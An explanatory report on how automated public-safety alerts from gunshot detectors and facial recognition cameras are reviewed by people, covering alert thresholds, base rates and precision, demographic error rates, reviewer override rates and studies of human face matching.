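# Human oversight of AI alerts in urban public safety: accountability, audit and alert design

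## How an automated alert travels from sensor to police officer

Police forces, city governments, schools and hospitals use software that monitors microphones, cameras or telephone calls for signs of danger and notifies a person when it finds one. This notification, called an alert, means that the system may have detected a person, object, sound or event that calls for a response. The company that develops the system, and often keeps running it, is the provider. The organization that uses it is the deployer. Depending on the system, several people or only the police officer may have the chance to stop a wrong alert before the officer acts on it.

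### The main types of system

Acoustic gunshot detection uses outdoor microphones to pick up short, sharp sounds, work out where they came from and separate gunfire from fireworks and backfiring cars. The best-known product is ShotSpotter, from the American company SoundThinking.

Camera-based weapon detection searches video for the shape of a gun and forwards the picture when it finds one, so the weapon must be in view. SoundThinking's SafePointe instead uses magnetic sensors at a building's entrance to look for concealed weapons.

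Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The software converts each face into a string of numbers and calculates how similar it is to each entry on the list. Number-plate readers photograph passing vehicles, convert the plates to text and search for them on a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. An alert can be wrong because the software misread a character or because the plate should have been removed from the list.

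Video analysis of crowds or behaviour looks for patterns such as dangerous crowding, a fall or a fight. Suspicious behaviour is harder to define than a gun. Austin, Texas, paused a plan for park cameras that would "analyze behavior" because of doubts about civil liberties and effectiveness, according to Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing*, an overview from January 2026. The same article describes an on-screen assistant named Cora that follows emergency calls at Sno911, the dispatch agency for Snohomish County near Seattle, and suggests questions or instructions to the dispatcher. These suggestions are mostly advice rather than alerts, but the dispatcher still has to decide, with a caller on the line, whether to follow them.

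### One gunshot alert, stage by stage

SoundThinking's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and *ShotSpotter* (2026), the New York City Police Department's published policy for the system, describe what happens after someone fires a gun in a New York street, the first from the company's side and the second from the police side.

**Sensor.** SoundThinking, the provider, controls almost all of this stage. The NYPD asks for coverage in areas with repeated shootings, but the company's engineers choose where each sensor goes, and the police cannot see the list of locations. The company typically installs 15 to 25 sensors per square mile. Each one filters out steady noise such as traffic. When it picks up a sudden, brief sound, it sends the company's servers the exact time and angle of arrival and a description of the sound's sharpness, strength, duration, and how fast it rises and fades.

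The servers then look for the same pulse at three or more sensors and calculate its origin. A shot that reaches only two sensors produces no alert. Sound travels about 343 metres per second, so a sensor that registers the bang a tenth of a second after another is about 34 metres farther from the gun. Several such differences, combined with the angles, narrow the source to one point on the map. An echo can shift that point because the reflected sound takes a longer path.

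**Score and threshold.** A classifier, a program trained on recordings of gunfire and other bangs, now assesses the pulse. Classifiers commonly produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system issues an alert. In facial recognition, for example, some British police systems use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and disregard any lower similarity, according to POST, the UK Parliament's office of science and technology. ShotSpotter's classifier works as a first filter. It removes sounds it rates as "obviously non-gunfire", so the company's reviewers never hear them. If one of those sounds was a real shot, the result is a missed event, a real event that triggered no alert, and probably nobody will notice unless a resident calls.

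The provider also runs this filter, though the deployer's contract can influence how cautious it is. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that the performance targets in New York "focus on avoiding 'missed incidents'" and do not measure whether alerts lead to confirmed shootings. A provider with such a contract has good reason to let doubtful sounds through. A draft of the NYPD policy said that ShotSpotter does not use artificial intelligence, but the department removed the sentence after public comments pointed to the lack of standard definitions. SoundThinking now calls itself a "physical-world AI company".

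The **reviewer** checks an alert before it goes to the people who act on it. ShotSpotter's reviewers work for the company around the clock, mainly from offices in Fremont, California, and Washington, D.C. In New York, they receive the suspect sound with one second of audio on either side. The company says an alert usually goes out about 45 seconds after gunfire, including the review. Its confidential guide for reviewers, which AP reported on, lists factors such as whether the sound has the cadence of gunfire and whether the audio pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree". These are judgement calls, and a reviewer can mistakenly pass on a firework or dismiss a gunshot.

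**Dispatch.** The deployer is in charge from this point. The alert appears on a screen at NYPD Operations. An officer or civilian there notifies the Communications Section, whose staff type the incident into the dispatch system by hand, and a radio dispatcher assigns a patrol unit. Each hand-over takes time, but it also lets someone add what they know, for instance that three callers on the same block have complained about fireworks. Hand-overs can also drop the uncertainty in the alert, so that the patrol unit is told about a shooting rather than a possible gunshot.

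When the officer arrives, they decide what to do. They may find a wounded person, cartridge cases, a witness, or an empty pavement. Interpreting an empty pavement depends partly on how long the officer took to get there, which police records do not always show. In 2023, the Chicago Office of Inspector General, a city watchdog, examined how often officers recorded their times when answering 911 calls and why so many times were missing. In its *CPD 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting Follow up* (2026), the office concluded that the police had still not implemented two of the five corrective actions.

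**Outcome code.** Someone closes the incident with a code for what the officers found. American dispatchers call this code a disposition. Entering it takes seconds and is easy to skip. Between January 2020 and May 2021, Chicago dispatched police to 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts, of which 41,830 have a recorded outcome, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*. The other 8,346, about one in six, have no outcome in the dispatch data.

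The log is the record that a system and its users make of each alert, decision and outcome. For a gunshot alert, it is kept in at least two places. The provider has the audio and the times when the dispatcher received and acknowledged the alert, while the police have the dispatch entry and the outcome code. An auditor needs both sets of records and a way to match them.

The NYPD and SoundThinking describe audio retention differently. Under the NYPD policy, sensors delete their audio after 24 hours, and only confirmed gunfire is kept longer. SoundThinking says its sensors keep audio for 30 hours and that it keeps the short recording of a triggering incident indefinitely. Unless the company keeps the recordings its reviewers rejected, anyone checking whether those included real gunfire has only about a day to do so.

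### False alerts and unconfirmed alerts

A false alert is one that somebody has shown to be wrong, such as a firework that the system reported as a gunshot. An unconfirmed alert is one for which responders found no evidence either way. Real gunfire can go unconfirmed because a person can fire into the air and drive off, revolvers keep their spent cases in the cylinder, and officers searching a dark lot will miss some of the cases that other guns eject.

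San Jose, California, tested a gunshot detector from Flock Safety in 2023. After the company recalibrated the sensors that July, police confirmed 81 percent of alerts as gunfire and 7 percent as false, and could not determine whether the other 12 percent were gunfire, according to Northeastern University's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling*. The system's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, was therefore between 81 and 93 percent, depending on how many of the undetermined alerts were gunfire.

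In Chicago the undetermined part was far larger, and people have disputed it ever since. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime for 4,556 alerts. In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, SoundThinking rightly objected to the inference that the rest were false. It also argued that an alert is itself digital evidence that gunfire occurred. That argument may have some force in an investigation, but it cannot establish how accurate the system is, because it assumes that the alerts are accurate.

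The word "confirmed" also has two meanings. The Chicago watchdog described all 50,176 alerts as "confirmed" because the provider's reviewers had accepted them as probable gunshots. New York's auditors use "confirmed shootings" for cases that the police substantiated. An alert can therefore meet the Chicago definition without meeting the New York one. In this report, "unconfirmed" refers to what responders found.

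### Forms of human oversight, and automation bias

Human oversight means arrangements by which people can understand, check, override or stop an automated system. Officials use the phrase for at least three different arrangements:

- **Approving each alert.** Nothing goes out until a person has said yes. ShotSpotter's review centre works this way for every sound that gets past the classifier.
- **Monitoring and intervening.** Alerts go out by default while a person watches and can cancel one or switch the system off. A control-room supervisor might do this for number-plate alerts that go straight to patrol cars.
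- **Reviewing overall performance.** Someone examines many alerts after the fact and changes the threshold, the contract or the decision to use the system at all. The New York audit is an example.

A city can have people approve each alert, monitor the system as it runs, or review its records afterwards, and it can do any one of these without the others. Residents therefore learn little from being told that there is "a human in the loop". A person who approves alerts can stop a false one set off by a firework, but sees only one alert at a time and may never learn how it turned out. Someone reviewing a year of records can discover that a neighbourhood receives mostly wrong alerts, but too late for anyone an officer has already stopped. Monitoring works only if the supervisor notices the bad alert in time.

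The reviewer, the dispatcher and the officer are all exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking. It can affect people who are neither lazy nor credulous. A reviewer who opens a sound file already knows that the software has rated it as possible gunfire, and the dispatcher knows that a trained reviewer has accepted it. By the time the officer arrives, the alert seems to have been backed by everyone who handled it.

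This is why the number of checks is a poor measure of their strength. If two people each catch 80 percent of the false alerts they examine, and they judge independently, 4 in every 100 false alerts get past both. But if the second person always accepts the first's judgment, 20 in 100 get through, the same as with one checker.

### Use in 2026, and where the checking is getting shorter

ShotSpotter served 171 cities and 21 universities and companies on 30 June 2026, down from 178 and 22 six months earlier, according to SoundThinking's quarterly filing, *Form 10-Q* (2026). Chicago, once its largest customer, switched it off in 2024 and has debated a replacement since. More than 72 percent of voters backed a return to gunshot detection in a non-binding referendum, and two weeks later the council voted 43 to 7 to press for a new contract within 30 days, according to CBS News' *Chicago City Council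 seeks to force Mayor Brandon Johnson's hand*. The mayor wants to run a pilot first. At the same meeting, the council ordered an audit of all the city's suppliers of number-plate readers, due by April 2027. Detroit has extended its ShotSpotter contract to March 2027 while its police test other products, according to CBS News' *Detroit City Council OKs $2M ShotSpotter extension*.

Live facial recognition is growing faster, at least in Britain. POST counted 13 of 43 police forces in England and Wales using it in March 2026. Cameras there scanned 4.6 million faces during 2024. The government announced in January 2026 that it would buy 40 more camera vans and extend the technology to every force. The first permanently installed cameras began operating in south London in October 2025.

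Several of these developments leave less room for checking. Alerts do not have to pass through the chain of hand-overs used in New York. SoundThinking also offers an application that sends them directly to officers' phones and patrol-car computers, so an officer can set off before a dispatcher has looked at the alert. An alert can also turn nearby cameras towards the sound automatically. SoundThinking (2026) told investors that it had linked its alerts to police drones in 16 cities by the first quarter of 2026. In all these cases a reviewer still listens first, but the steps after that review are shortened or removed.

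Live facial recognition may have no separate review stage. The alert goes to police near the camera, and an officer on the spot decides whether to approach the person. In operator-initiated facial recognition, a newer British method, a single officer photographs someone with a phone, checks the face against a list during the encounter, judges the match and acts on it. South Wales and Gwent police use this method, and London's Metropolitan Police is trying it out.

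In December 2025, SoundThinking opened a centre in Orlando, Florida, to bring together the people who review SafePointe's weapon alerts (SoundThinking, 2025). They often review an alert within seconds.

### Alerts and search results

Police also use facial recognition to investigate past crimes, and the results can look much like alerts. In retrospective facial recognition, an investigator takes an image from footage, such as a shop's camera or a video doorbell, and searches a database of faces with it. The software returns a list of the most similar faces. With an alert, the system starts the process itself, while the person it has flagged is still passing the camera.

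Police in England and Wales ran 252,798 such searches in 2024, or about 21,000 a month. By December 2025, searches of the national police database alone exceeded 25,000 a month, according to a British government factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Checking the results involves more steps than checking a live alert. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer then reviews any match the operator confirms, together with the other evidence in the case.

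Studies and court cases about searches are also relevant to alerts because the human task is the same. Someone looks at two faces and decides whether they belong to the same person, knowing that a machine has matched them. If operators with time to think accept wrong matches, there is little reason to expect better from an officer who has a few seconds before the person is out of sight. POST notes that retrospective search was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026, under rules that call for both checks.

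Evidence from database searches applies less well to live alerts in other respects. A search produces a list of candidates, and the operator may be drawn to pick the best one even when the right person is not in the database, whereas a live alert usually proposes one match. An investigator also requests a search and expects the answer, while an officer on patrol receives alerts unprompted and may have already responded to five wrong ones that week. Studies of database searches cannot capture the effect of that history.

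## Detection thresholds and the share of alerts that are false

An officer who answers five wrong alerts in a week may still have a very accurate detector, because the number of wrong alerts depends on how many cases the system checks as well as how often it makes mistakes. A camera in a shopping street examines thousands of people who are on no police list for every one who is. Even if the system very rarely mistakes one of those thousands for someone on a list, it can produce more wrong alerts than right ones.

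### Base rate and precision

Three quantities determine a system's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct. The base rate, b, is the share of examined cases that contain what the system is looking for. The detection rate, s, is the share of those cases that trigger an alert, and the false-alert rate, f, is the share of all other cases that trigger one. Testers of facial recognition call s the true positive identification rate and f the false positive identification rate. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* uses these two measures.

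Suppose N faces pass a camera. N·b of them belong to people on the watchlist, and the system correctly flags N·s·b. The other N·(1 − b) faces belong to people who are not on it, and the system wrongly flags N·f·(1 − b) of those. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts removes N and leaves

precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

If a system scans 100,000 faces, 10 of which belong to wanted people, and detects 90 percent of the wanted people, it finds 9 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 in every 10,000 other people, it sends about 10 false alerts, so slightly more than half of its alerts are wrong. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, it sends about 1 false alert alongside the same 9 correct ones. The table adds a weaker system and a street with fewer wanted people.

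| Wanted people among 100,000 faces | False-alert rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 1 | 47% |

The system in the top row is right about 99.9 percent of the people who are not wanted, yet eleven out of twelve of its alerts are wrong. The system in the bottom row is ten times better than the one in the second row but has the same precision, because wanted people are ten times rarer. When the base rate is low, the ratio of correct to false alerts is close to s·b/f, so a false-alert rate means little without the base rate. Improving detection hardly helps. Even if a system found all 10 wanted people at 1 false alert in 10,000, half of its alerts would be wrong.

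### Errors per face and errors per alert

Police forces usually publish false alerts as a share of faces scanned. Western Australia's police tested live facial recognition from 22 June to 31 October 2026. After three months, the system had scanned 905,117 faces and issued 209 alerts, 8 of them incorrect, according to Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*. The incorrect alerts were 0.0009 percent of the faces scanned and 3.8 percent of the alerts issued.

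Both percentages are correct. The share of faces wrongly flagged is a passer-by's risk of a false alert. Once there is an alert, the officer looking at it and the person about to be stopped need the share of alerts that are false, which is more than 4,000 times larger. Eurasia Review's opinion article *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* argues that police should publish both percentages, along with the stops that follow alerts.

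Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* lists final totals of 1,380,882 faces, 292 alerts and 9 incorrect alerts over 100 deployments. The page gives the error rate as 0.00065 percent, which is the share of faces that led to an incorrect alert, and says this reflects "a high level of system accuracy". Incorrect alerts made up 3.1 percent of all alerts. The state's police commissioner said officers had spoken to all nine people wrongly flagged and arrested none, according to UA.News' *Western Australia Police scanned 1.38 million faces in trial*, which relayed a report in The Guardian.

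The same page gives separate figures for the Perth Royal Show, an agricultural fair, where the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and the system issued 15 alerts. That is about 1 alert for every 15,000 faces, compared with about 1 in 4,200 everywhere else. The base rate of listed people was apparently much lower in the fair's crowd. If the system wrongly flagged passers-by at the same rate in both settings, one or two of the 15 alerts at the fair would have been false, or around 10 percent, compared with under 3 percent elsewhere. The force did not say how many of the 15 were actually false.

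*MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every live facial recognition deployment by London's Metropolitan Police. Its rows to 16 October total about 2,880 alerts from roughly 4.65 million faces. Officers classed 17 of those alerts, or 0.6 percent, as false. Another 49 are listed as "true alerts unconfirmed", and even if all of them were false, the share would be 2.3 percent. These figures are approximate because the face counts are estimates and a few rows are inconsistent. For example, one September deployment in Bromley shows seven alerts but no classification for any of them.

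The force calculates its "false alert rate" per face scanned, so the rate can look low even when a large share of alerts is false. In Cricklewood on 3 August, one of six alerts was false, but the reported rate is 0.028 percent. The record lists the rate for a deployment in Uxbridge on 1 October as 0.00008 percent, a mistake that is easy to miss among so many zeros. One false alert among 12,308 faces is 0.008 percent, a hundred times more.

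British Transport Police, which polices the railways, had the opposite result. By June 2026 it had scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that by September the total had passed 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one false match and with no arrests directly from facial recognition.

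| Deployment | Faces per false alert | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, full trial (Western Australia Police Force) | 153,000 | 3.1% |
| London streets, 2026 to 16 October (Metropolitan Police) | about 270,000 | about 0.6% |
| London stations, to June 2026 (Big Brother Watch) | over 330,000 | 100% (1 of 1) |

The station trial had the lowest rate of false alerts per face and the highest share of alerts that were false. One error is too few to rank the systems, since chance could account for the difference from Western Australia. Still, the comparison shows that a force can report an excellent error rate for a system that never found the right person. The count of false alerts cannot show whether few people on the list used those stations or the cameras missed those who did.

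In all these figures, a correct alert is one that identified the right person, whether or not it led to any action. In Tooting on 26 March, the Met counted 15 correct alerts, which resulted in two arrests, one other outcome and 12 cases with no action. Half of Western Australia's alerts led officers to registered sex offenders, whom they "engaged with". UA.News reported that Bill Rowlings, the head of Civil Liberties Australia, objected to how police there calculated the error rate and said it should also account for how many of the 122 arrests end in convictions. Convictions would be a useful measure of the programme but a poor measure of the detector, because a court may acquit someone the camera identified correctly.

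### Moving the threshold

The deployer or provider can change the number of false alerts by moving the threshold, without improving the software. Raising the threshold removes false alerts but also some correct ones, because a wanted person with a lowered head may score no higher than a stranger who looks similar.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system set to a low threshold detects 9 of 10 wanted people and raises 10 false alerts. At a medium threshold it detects 8 and raises 1 false alert, and at a high threshold it detects 6 and raises almost none. Going from low to medium misses one more wanted person but spares nine passers-by a false alert, while going from medium to high misses two more and spares about one. Mathematics can describe these trade-offs, but choosing a threshold also requires deciding how bad it is to miss a wanted person and how bad it is to flag a passer-by.

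Let p be the probability that a particular event is real, given its score and what is known about the place. Let C_false be the cost of a false alert and C_miss the cost of a missed event, and treat correct decisions as costing nothing. Issuing an alert then has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_false, and staying silent has an expected cost of p·C_miss. The alert is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p)·C_false < p·C_miss

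Adding p·C_false to both sides gives C_false < p·(C_false + C_miss), and therefore the rule is to alert when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed event and a false alert are equally bad, the system should alert when the event is more likely real than not. If a city considers an unanswered shooting 19 times as bad as sending a patrol car to a firework, the system should alert at any probability above 5 percent. Close to that threshold, 19 of every 20 alerts will be false even when the system is working as the city intended. A high share of false alerts may therefore reflect a tradeoff that someone accepted, and does not prove that the detector is bad or the threshold badly chosen.

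The probability p is different from the score on the screen. A similarity of 0.64 does not mean a 64 percent chance that two photographs show the same person. Converting the score to a probability also requires the base rate, which here is the share of passers-by who are on the list. If a match is 10,000 times more likely for a listed person than for a stranger, it is about 91 percent likely to be right where 1 passer-by in 1,000 is on the list, but only about 9 percent likely where 1 in 100,000 is.

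The Met used a threshold of 0.64 at every deployment in its 2026 record, with a watchlist of 15,000 to 19,000 people. Yet the system flagged 1 face in about 700 in Croydon on 16 April and 1 in 28,000 in Leicester Square on 6 August. Using the same threshold across the city therefore cannot make alerts equally likely to be correct everywhere.

### Who sets the costs

Whoever sets the detection threshold does so before any reviewer sees an alert, usually without saying how they weighed the harm of false alerts against that of missed events. Western Australia Police Force sets its own threshold, which it describes as "conservative". SoundThinking sets the threshold for ShotSpotter, subject to contract targets such as New York's for missed incidents. Most of the harm from an error falls on people outside the police force and the supplier, such as a stranger whom officers stop in the street after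 a false alert, or the victim of a shooting that the system missed and nobody reported.

The harm from a false alert is hard to compare with the harm from a missed one because it ranges from a short conversation to an armed stop, depending on what the officer does next. Setting C_false at the few seconds a reviewer needs to dismiss a bad match would justify a very low threshold, but only if the reviewer does dismiss it.

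An outsider can sometimes infer from a threshold how the deployer weighs missed events against false alerts. If only one in ten of the alerts that barely cross the threshold is correct, the deployer is acting as though a missed event were nine times as bad as a false alert. This calculation requires the outcomes of those borderline alerts. Using the average precision of all alerts would include the easy cases far above the threshold and make the policy look more cautious about raising alerts than it is.

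### San José before and after recalibration

San José's test of Flock Safety's gunshot detector shows how quickly precision, the share of alerts that are correct, can change. In the first four months, beginning in February 2023, the system sent police 123 alerts. Police confirmed 50 percent as gunfire and found that 34 percent were other sounds, such as fireworks, construction or backfiring cars, according to Northeastern University. The other 16 percent were undetermined, so precision was between 50 and 66 percent. After a recalibration in July, police confirmed 81 percent of alerts as gunfire and found that 7 percent were false.

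These 2023 figures cover one company's product and are valuable mainly because the city published them. San José appeared to be the only American city that required its police to disclose such data. The figures come from the City of San José's *Annual Data Usage Report for Gunshot Detection Technology* (2024), which meets the city's reporting rules for technologies that collect personal information. The police department owns the report, so the people who responded to the alerts also judged whether they were false.

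How those verdicts are coded matters as much as who supplies them. San José codes each alert as gunfire, not gunfire, or undetermined. The Met labels each alert true or false, then marks that label as confirmed or unconfirmed. An alert that nobody could resolve is therefore not counted as a success in San José, but in London it can be recorded as an unconfirmed true alert. This makes little difference in London, where such cases are under 2 percent of the total. It could completely change the result for a gunshot system, because officers often find nothing at the scene.

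The improvement in San José also has several possible explanations. Better software could have distinguished fireworks from gunfire more reliably without missing more real shots. Or the company could have raised the threshold for an alert, which would increase precision but leave more gunfire undetected. Fireworks are seasonal, so the mix of sounds may also have changed between the two periods. To choose between these explanations, the city would need to know how many shots the sensors missed before and after July.

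### Error rates for different groups

An average false match rate can also hide differences between groups. Facial recognition may give two different people from one group higher similarity scores, on average, than two different people from another. A single threshold then produces more false matches in the first group. Raising the threshold reduces false matches in both groups, so few people are affected, but the ratio between the groups' false match rates may remain.

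Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (2023), tested facial recognition software from the Japanese company NEC for the Met and South Wales Police. With a watchlist of 10,000 and a threshold of 0.6, the system wrongly matched 1 person in 6,000, according to Computer Weekly, and differences between demographic groups were not statistically significant. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reported that at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, false matches became more common and a significant imbalance appeared, with more Black people among those affected.

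The laboratory found one false match at a threshold of 0.62 and none at 0.64. A test with no false matches cannot show whether error rates differ between groups, and the Met has since recorded 17 false alerts at 0.64 in 2026. ID Tech Wire, a trade publication, therefore went too far in concluding that the 0.64 setting completely eliminated the possibility of demographic bias.

The stricter setting appears to have greatly reduced the number of false alerts. At the 2023 test's rate of 1 in 6,000, the 4.65 million faces in the Met's 2026 record would have produced about 775 false alerts, roughly a fifth of all alerts. The comparison is rough because street conditions differ from test conditions and the software may have changed. The watchlist has also grown, which should have made errors more common.

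In street use, the remaining errors may still fall unevenly across ethnic groups. In the year to September 2025, the Met's system wrongly flagged 10 people, eight of them Black, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Officers did not stop four of the ten and spoke to the others for less than five minutes. Ten cases are a small sample, but even if half of everyone who passed the cameras had been Black, chance would produce eight or more out of ten only about once in 18 such years. Part of the imbalance could come from where police sent the cameras or from who was on the watchlist, and nobody can separate these causes without knowing the ethnicity of the people scanned.

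The laboratory found much larger differences when it tested the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database for suspects. The software wrongly returned a match for 5.5 percent of Black subjects, 4.0 percent of Asian subjects and 0.04 percent of white subjects, according to Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. The Morning Star reported that these rates applied at a lower setting. At these rates, 10,000 searches for Black people who are not in the database would produce a wrong candidate in 550 searches, compared with 4 in the same number of searches for white people.

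The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that at the setting police used, the software found the right person in over 99 percent of searches when that person was in the database. It also acknowledges that the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". A search system set to miss almost nobody must accept weaker matches, and here the resulting errors fell very unevenly across groups.

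The government relied on trained staff to catch those errors while it bought a replacement. The Home Office says the new software, from the French company Idemia, can run at settings with no significant demographic variation. Police are due to receive it in 2027. The threshold could also be changed in the meantime, and a government inspection has since reviewed the changes that followed the laboratory's findings, as Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reported in November 2026.

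### Why missed events are hard to count

A false alert leaves a record and often an annoyed witness, while a missed event usually leaves neither. If a wanted man walks past a camera and scores 0.63, too low to trigger an alert, the system does nothing. In Western Australia, it also immediately deletes his data, as it does for everyone who triggers no alert. This protects the privacy of more than a million people, but it also prevents anyone from rerunning the footage later at a lower threshold to see whom the system missed.

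Testers can measure how many people the software misses by using people whose identities they know. In the 2023 test, the NEC software correctly matched 89 percent of those on the watchlist at thresholds of 0.6 and above, and so missed about one in nine, according to a Met statement that Sims quoted. If the same rate held on London's streets in 2026, the roughly 2,860 correct alerts would imply about 350 missed people. The true number could be higher, since real suspects may hide their faces or no longer resemble an old custody photograph.

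For gunfire, a city can compare its alerts with an independent source such as emergency calls. Suppose the sensors detect 80 confirmed shootings, residents report 60, and 48 are in both sets. The sensors detected 48 of the 60 reported shootings, or 80 percent. If they also detected 80 percent of the shootings that nobody reported, there were 100 in total and the sensors missed 20.

This estimate assumes that a sensor is equally likely to detect a shot whether or not a resident hears it. In practice, a loud shot in an open street is more likely to reach both, and a muffled one behind a building may reach neither. The estimate will therefore undercount missed shootings, especially quiet ones.

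## The person who checks an alert before it is passed on

After the software issues an alert, a reviewer may still stop it. Reviewers have thresholds too, although nobody records them as numbers. One reviewer passes on any bang that might be a gunshot, while another wants to be nearly sure. The stricter reviewer stops more fireworks and more real shots, just as a higher threshold in the software would. A reviewer's threshold can also change during the working day, and one cause is knowing how the software classified the sound.

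### What reviewers see and what they can change

At ShotSpotter's review centre, the computer pings each time the algorithm flags a possible shot. The BBC's *Inside the controversial US gunshot-detection firm* describes one reviewer, a former teacher named Ginger Ammon, at work. In less than 60 seconds, she listened to the recording, studied its waveform, checked how many sensors had picked up the sound and whether they formed a directional pattern, and clicked a button to send the police.

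Reviewers can also overrule the software. The company's confidential 19-page manual, which the Associated Press described in January 2023, lets them decide whether a sound is a gunshot, fireworks, thunder or something else. One factor it lists is "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind". Yet the manual also lets compelling audio outweigh every other sign, and reviewers have less than a minute to decide. A reviewer who waited for certainty would report few muffled or distant shots, and performance targets like New York's count missed shots as failures.

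Paul Greene, a ShotSpotter employee who often testifies about the system, said at a 2013 court hearing that the company likes to hire former soldiers and police officers, who know firearms, and musicians, who tend to have a better ear, the Associated Press reported. SoundThinking says its reviewers complete two months of training and must detect gunfire with 99 percent accuracy. The significance of that figure depends on the sounds in the test, because telling clear gunshots from thunder is much easier than telling gunshots from fireworks on the Fourth of July.

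Unlike a gunshot reviewer, someone checking a camera-based weapon alert, whether at the provider's office or a school's security desk, can see the object that set it off. They must decide whether the dark shape in a person's hand is a gun, a phone or an umbrella handle. A picture is less help with SafePointe, which is used to find weapons under clothing. Reviewers have little time in both cases because the person may be a few steps from the door, and SoundThinking's weapon reviewers often decide within seconds.

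The possible harms also give these reviewers a reason to pass alerts on. If a school considers a missed gun 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary alert, then under the rule p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss) the reviewer should pass on anything with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a gun. Such a reviewer would stop only the most obvious mistakes. Treating an unnecessary alert as minor makes sense if it brings a teacher to look, but much less sense if it brings armed police.

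Facial recognition operators check an alert by comparing two faces. The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2025) sets out their duties in a trial at British ports, where Immigration Enforcement looks for people under deportation orders. The operator assesses each alert and logs that assessment, the decision on whether to approach the person, and the result. Operators may also have to adjust the threshold for a particular watchlist image, and they report any concerns about the system to the commander, who can suspend the deployment. They cannot order anyone to stop a person, and the officer who would make the approach has the final decision. The procedures forbid treating an approach as the automatic result of an alert.

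Operators who search the Police National Database instead choose one candidate or none from a list, and they have more time.

### How often reviewers overrule the software

ShotSpotter told the Associated Press in 2021 that its reviewers agreed with the machine's classification more than 90 percent of the time. The company did not answer when the AP later asked whether that was still true.

Nobody can use the published disagreement rate to work out how many false alerts the reviewers remove, because it does not separate two kinds of correction. A rate of 10 percent could mean that reviewers drop 10 of every 100 sounds because the software has mistaken fireworks for gunfire, so the police receive fewer alerts than the software alone would send. But reviewers might instead relabel as gunfire 10 of every 100 sounds that the software took for fireworks, in which case the police receive more.

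In a 2020 Chicago murder case, ShotSpotter's algorithm classified a sound as a firecracker with 98 percent confidence, and a reviewer quickly changed the label to gunshot. Prosecutors used ShotSpotter data as evidence against the defendant, Michael Williams, who spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence. The reviewer may still have been right about the sound, since the case involved a shooting.

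ShotSpotter could answer much of this from its own records. They should show how many sounds each reviewer rejects and which way reviewers change classifications, and the company could check whether two reviewers classify the same clip the same way. It acknowledges having further training and operational materials but calls them trade secrets. It also cites a 97 percent accuracy rate, which an analytics firm it hired has verified. That rate covers the software and the reviewers together, so it cannot show how much the reviewers contribute.

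Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice-recognition scientist, told the Associated Press that he did not know whether the system and a reviewer would outperform the system alone, and that the company should run a validation to find out. In a 2022 study he worked on, a voice-recognition system identified voices better than every human listener did. Gunfire may be different, but testing the reviewers would be fairly simple. The company could collect sounds of known origin, let the software classify them, and count how many errors the reviewers correct and how many they introduce.

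### Judging faces with an algorithm's help

People are surprisingly bad at comparing strangers' faces, even without a computer. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues asked passport officers to compare photographs with the people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 percent of the fraudulent photos. On further tests they did no better than students or the general public, however long they had been in the job.

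A year later, White, Dunn and colleagues tested people on the lists of candidates that search software produces (*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, 2015). The lists came from software made by Cognitec, whose product British police use for database searches. For each passport applicant, the software picked the eight most similar faces from more than a million Australian passport photos. On half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an older photo of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or answer that the applicant was not there.

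Students with no time limit got 45 percent of the lists right for adult applicants and 39 percent for children. The researchers then gave three other groups 18 seconds per list:

| Group | Number of people | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Passport officers who used the software daily | 24 | 48.1% |
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

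Anyone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50 percent but caught no fraud. The officers were therefore more useful than that comparison suggests, though it does show how often they picked out a stranger or overlooked the applicant. The examiners did better because they chose the wrong face less often, but they were just as likely as everyone else to say that nobody matched when the applicant was on the list.

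The software makes the human task harder because it selects, from a million people, the strangers who look most like the applicant. A larger database supplies closer lookalikes. This may explain why participants in the same study were slightly more accurate with non-Caucasian applicants, the reverse of the usual finding. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had fewer lookalikes to choose from for other applicants.

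Individual officers scored from 20 to 85 percent, and years of service did not predict who did well. An employer would therefore learn more from testing reviewers than from asking about their experience.

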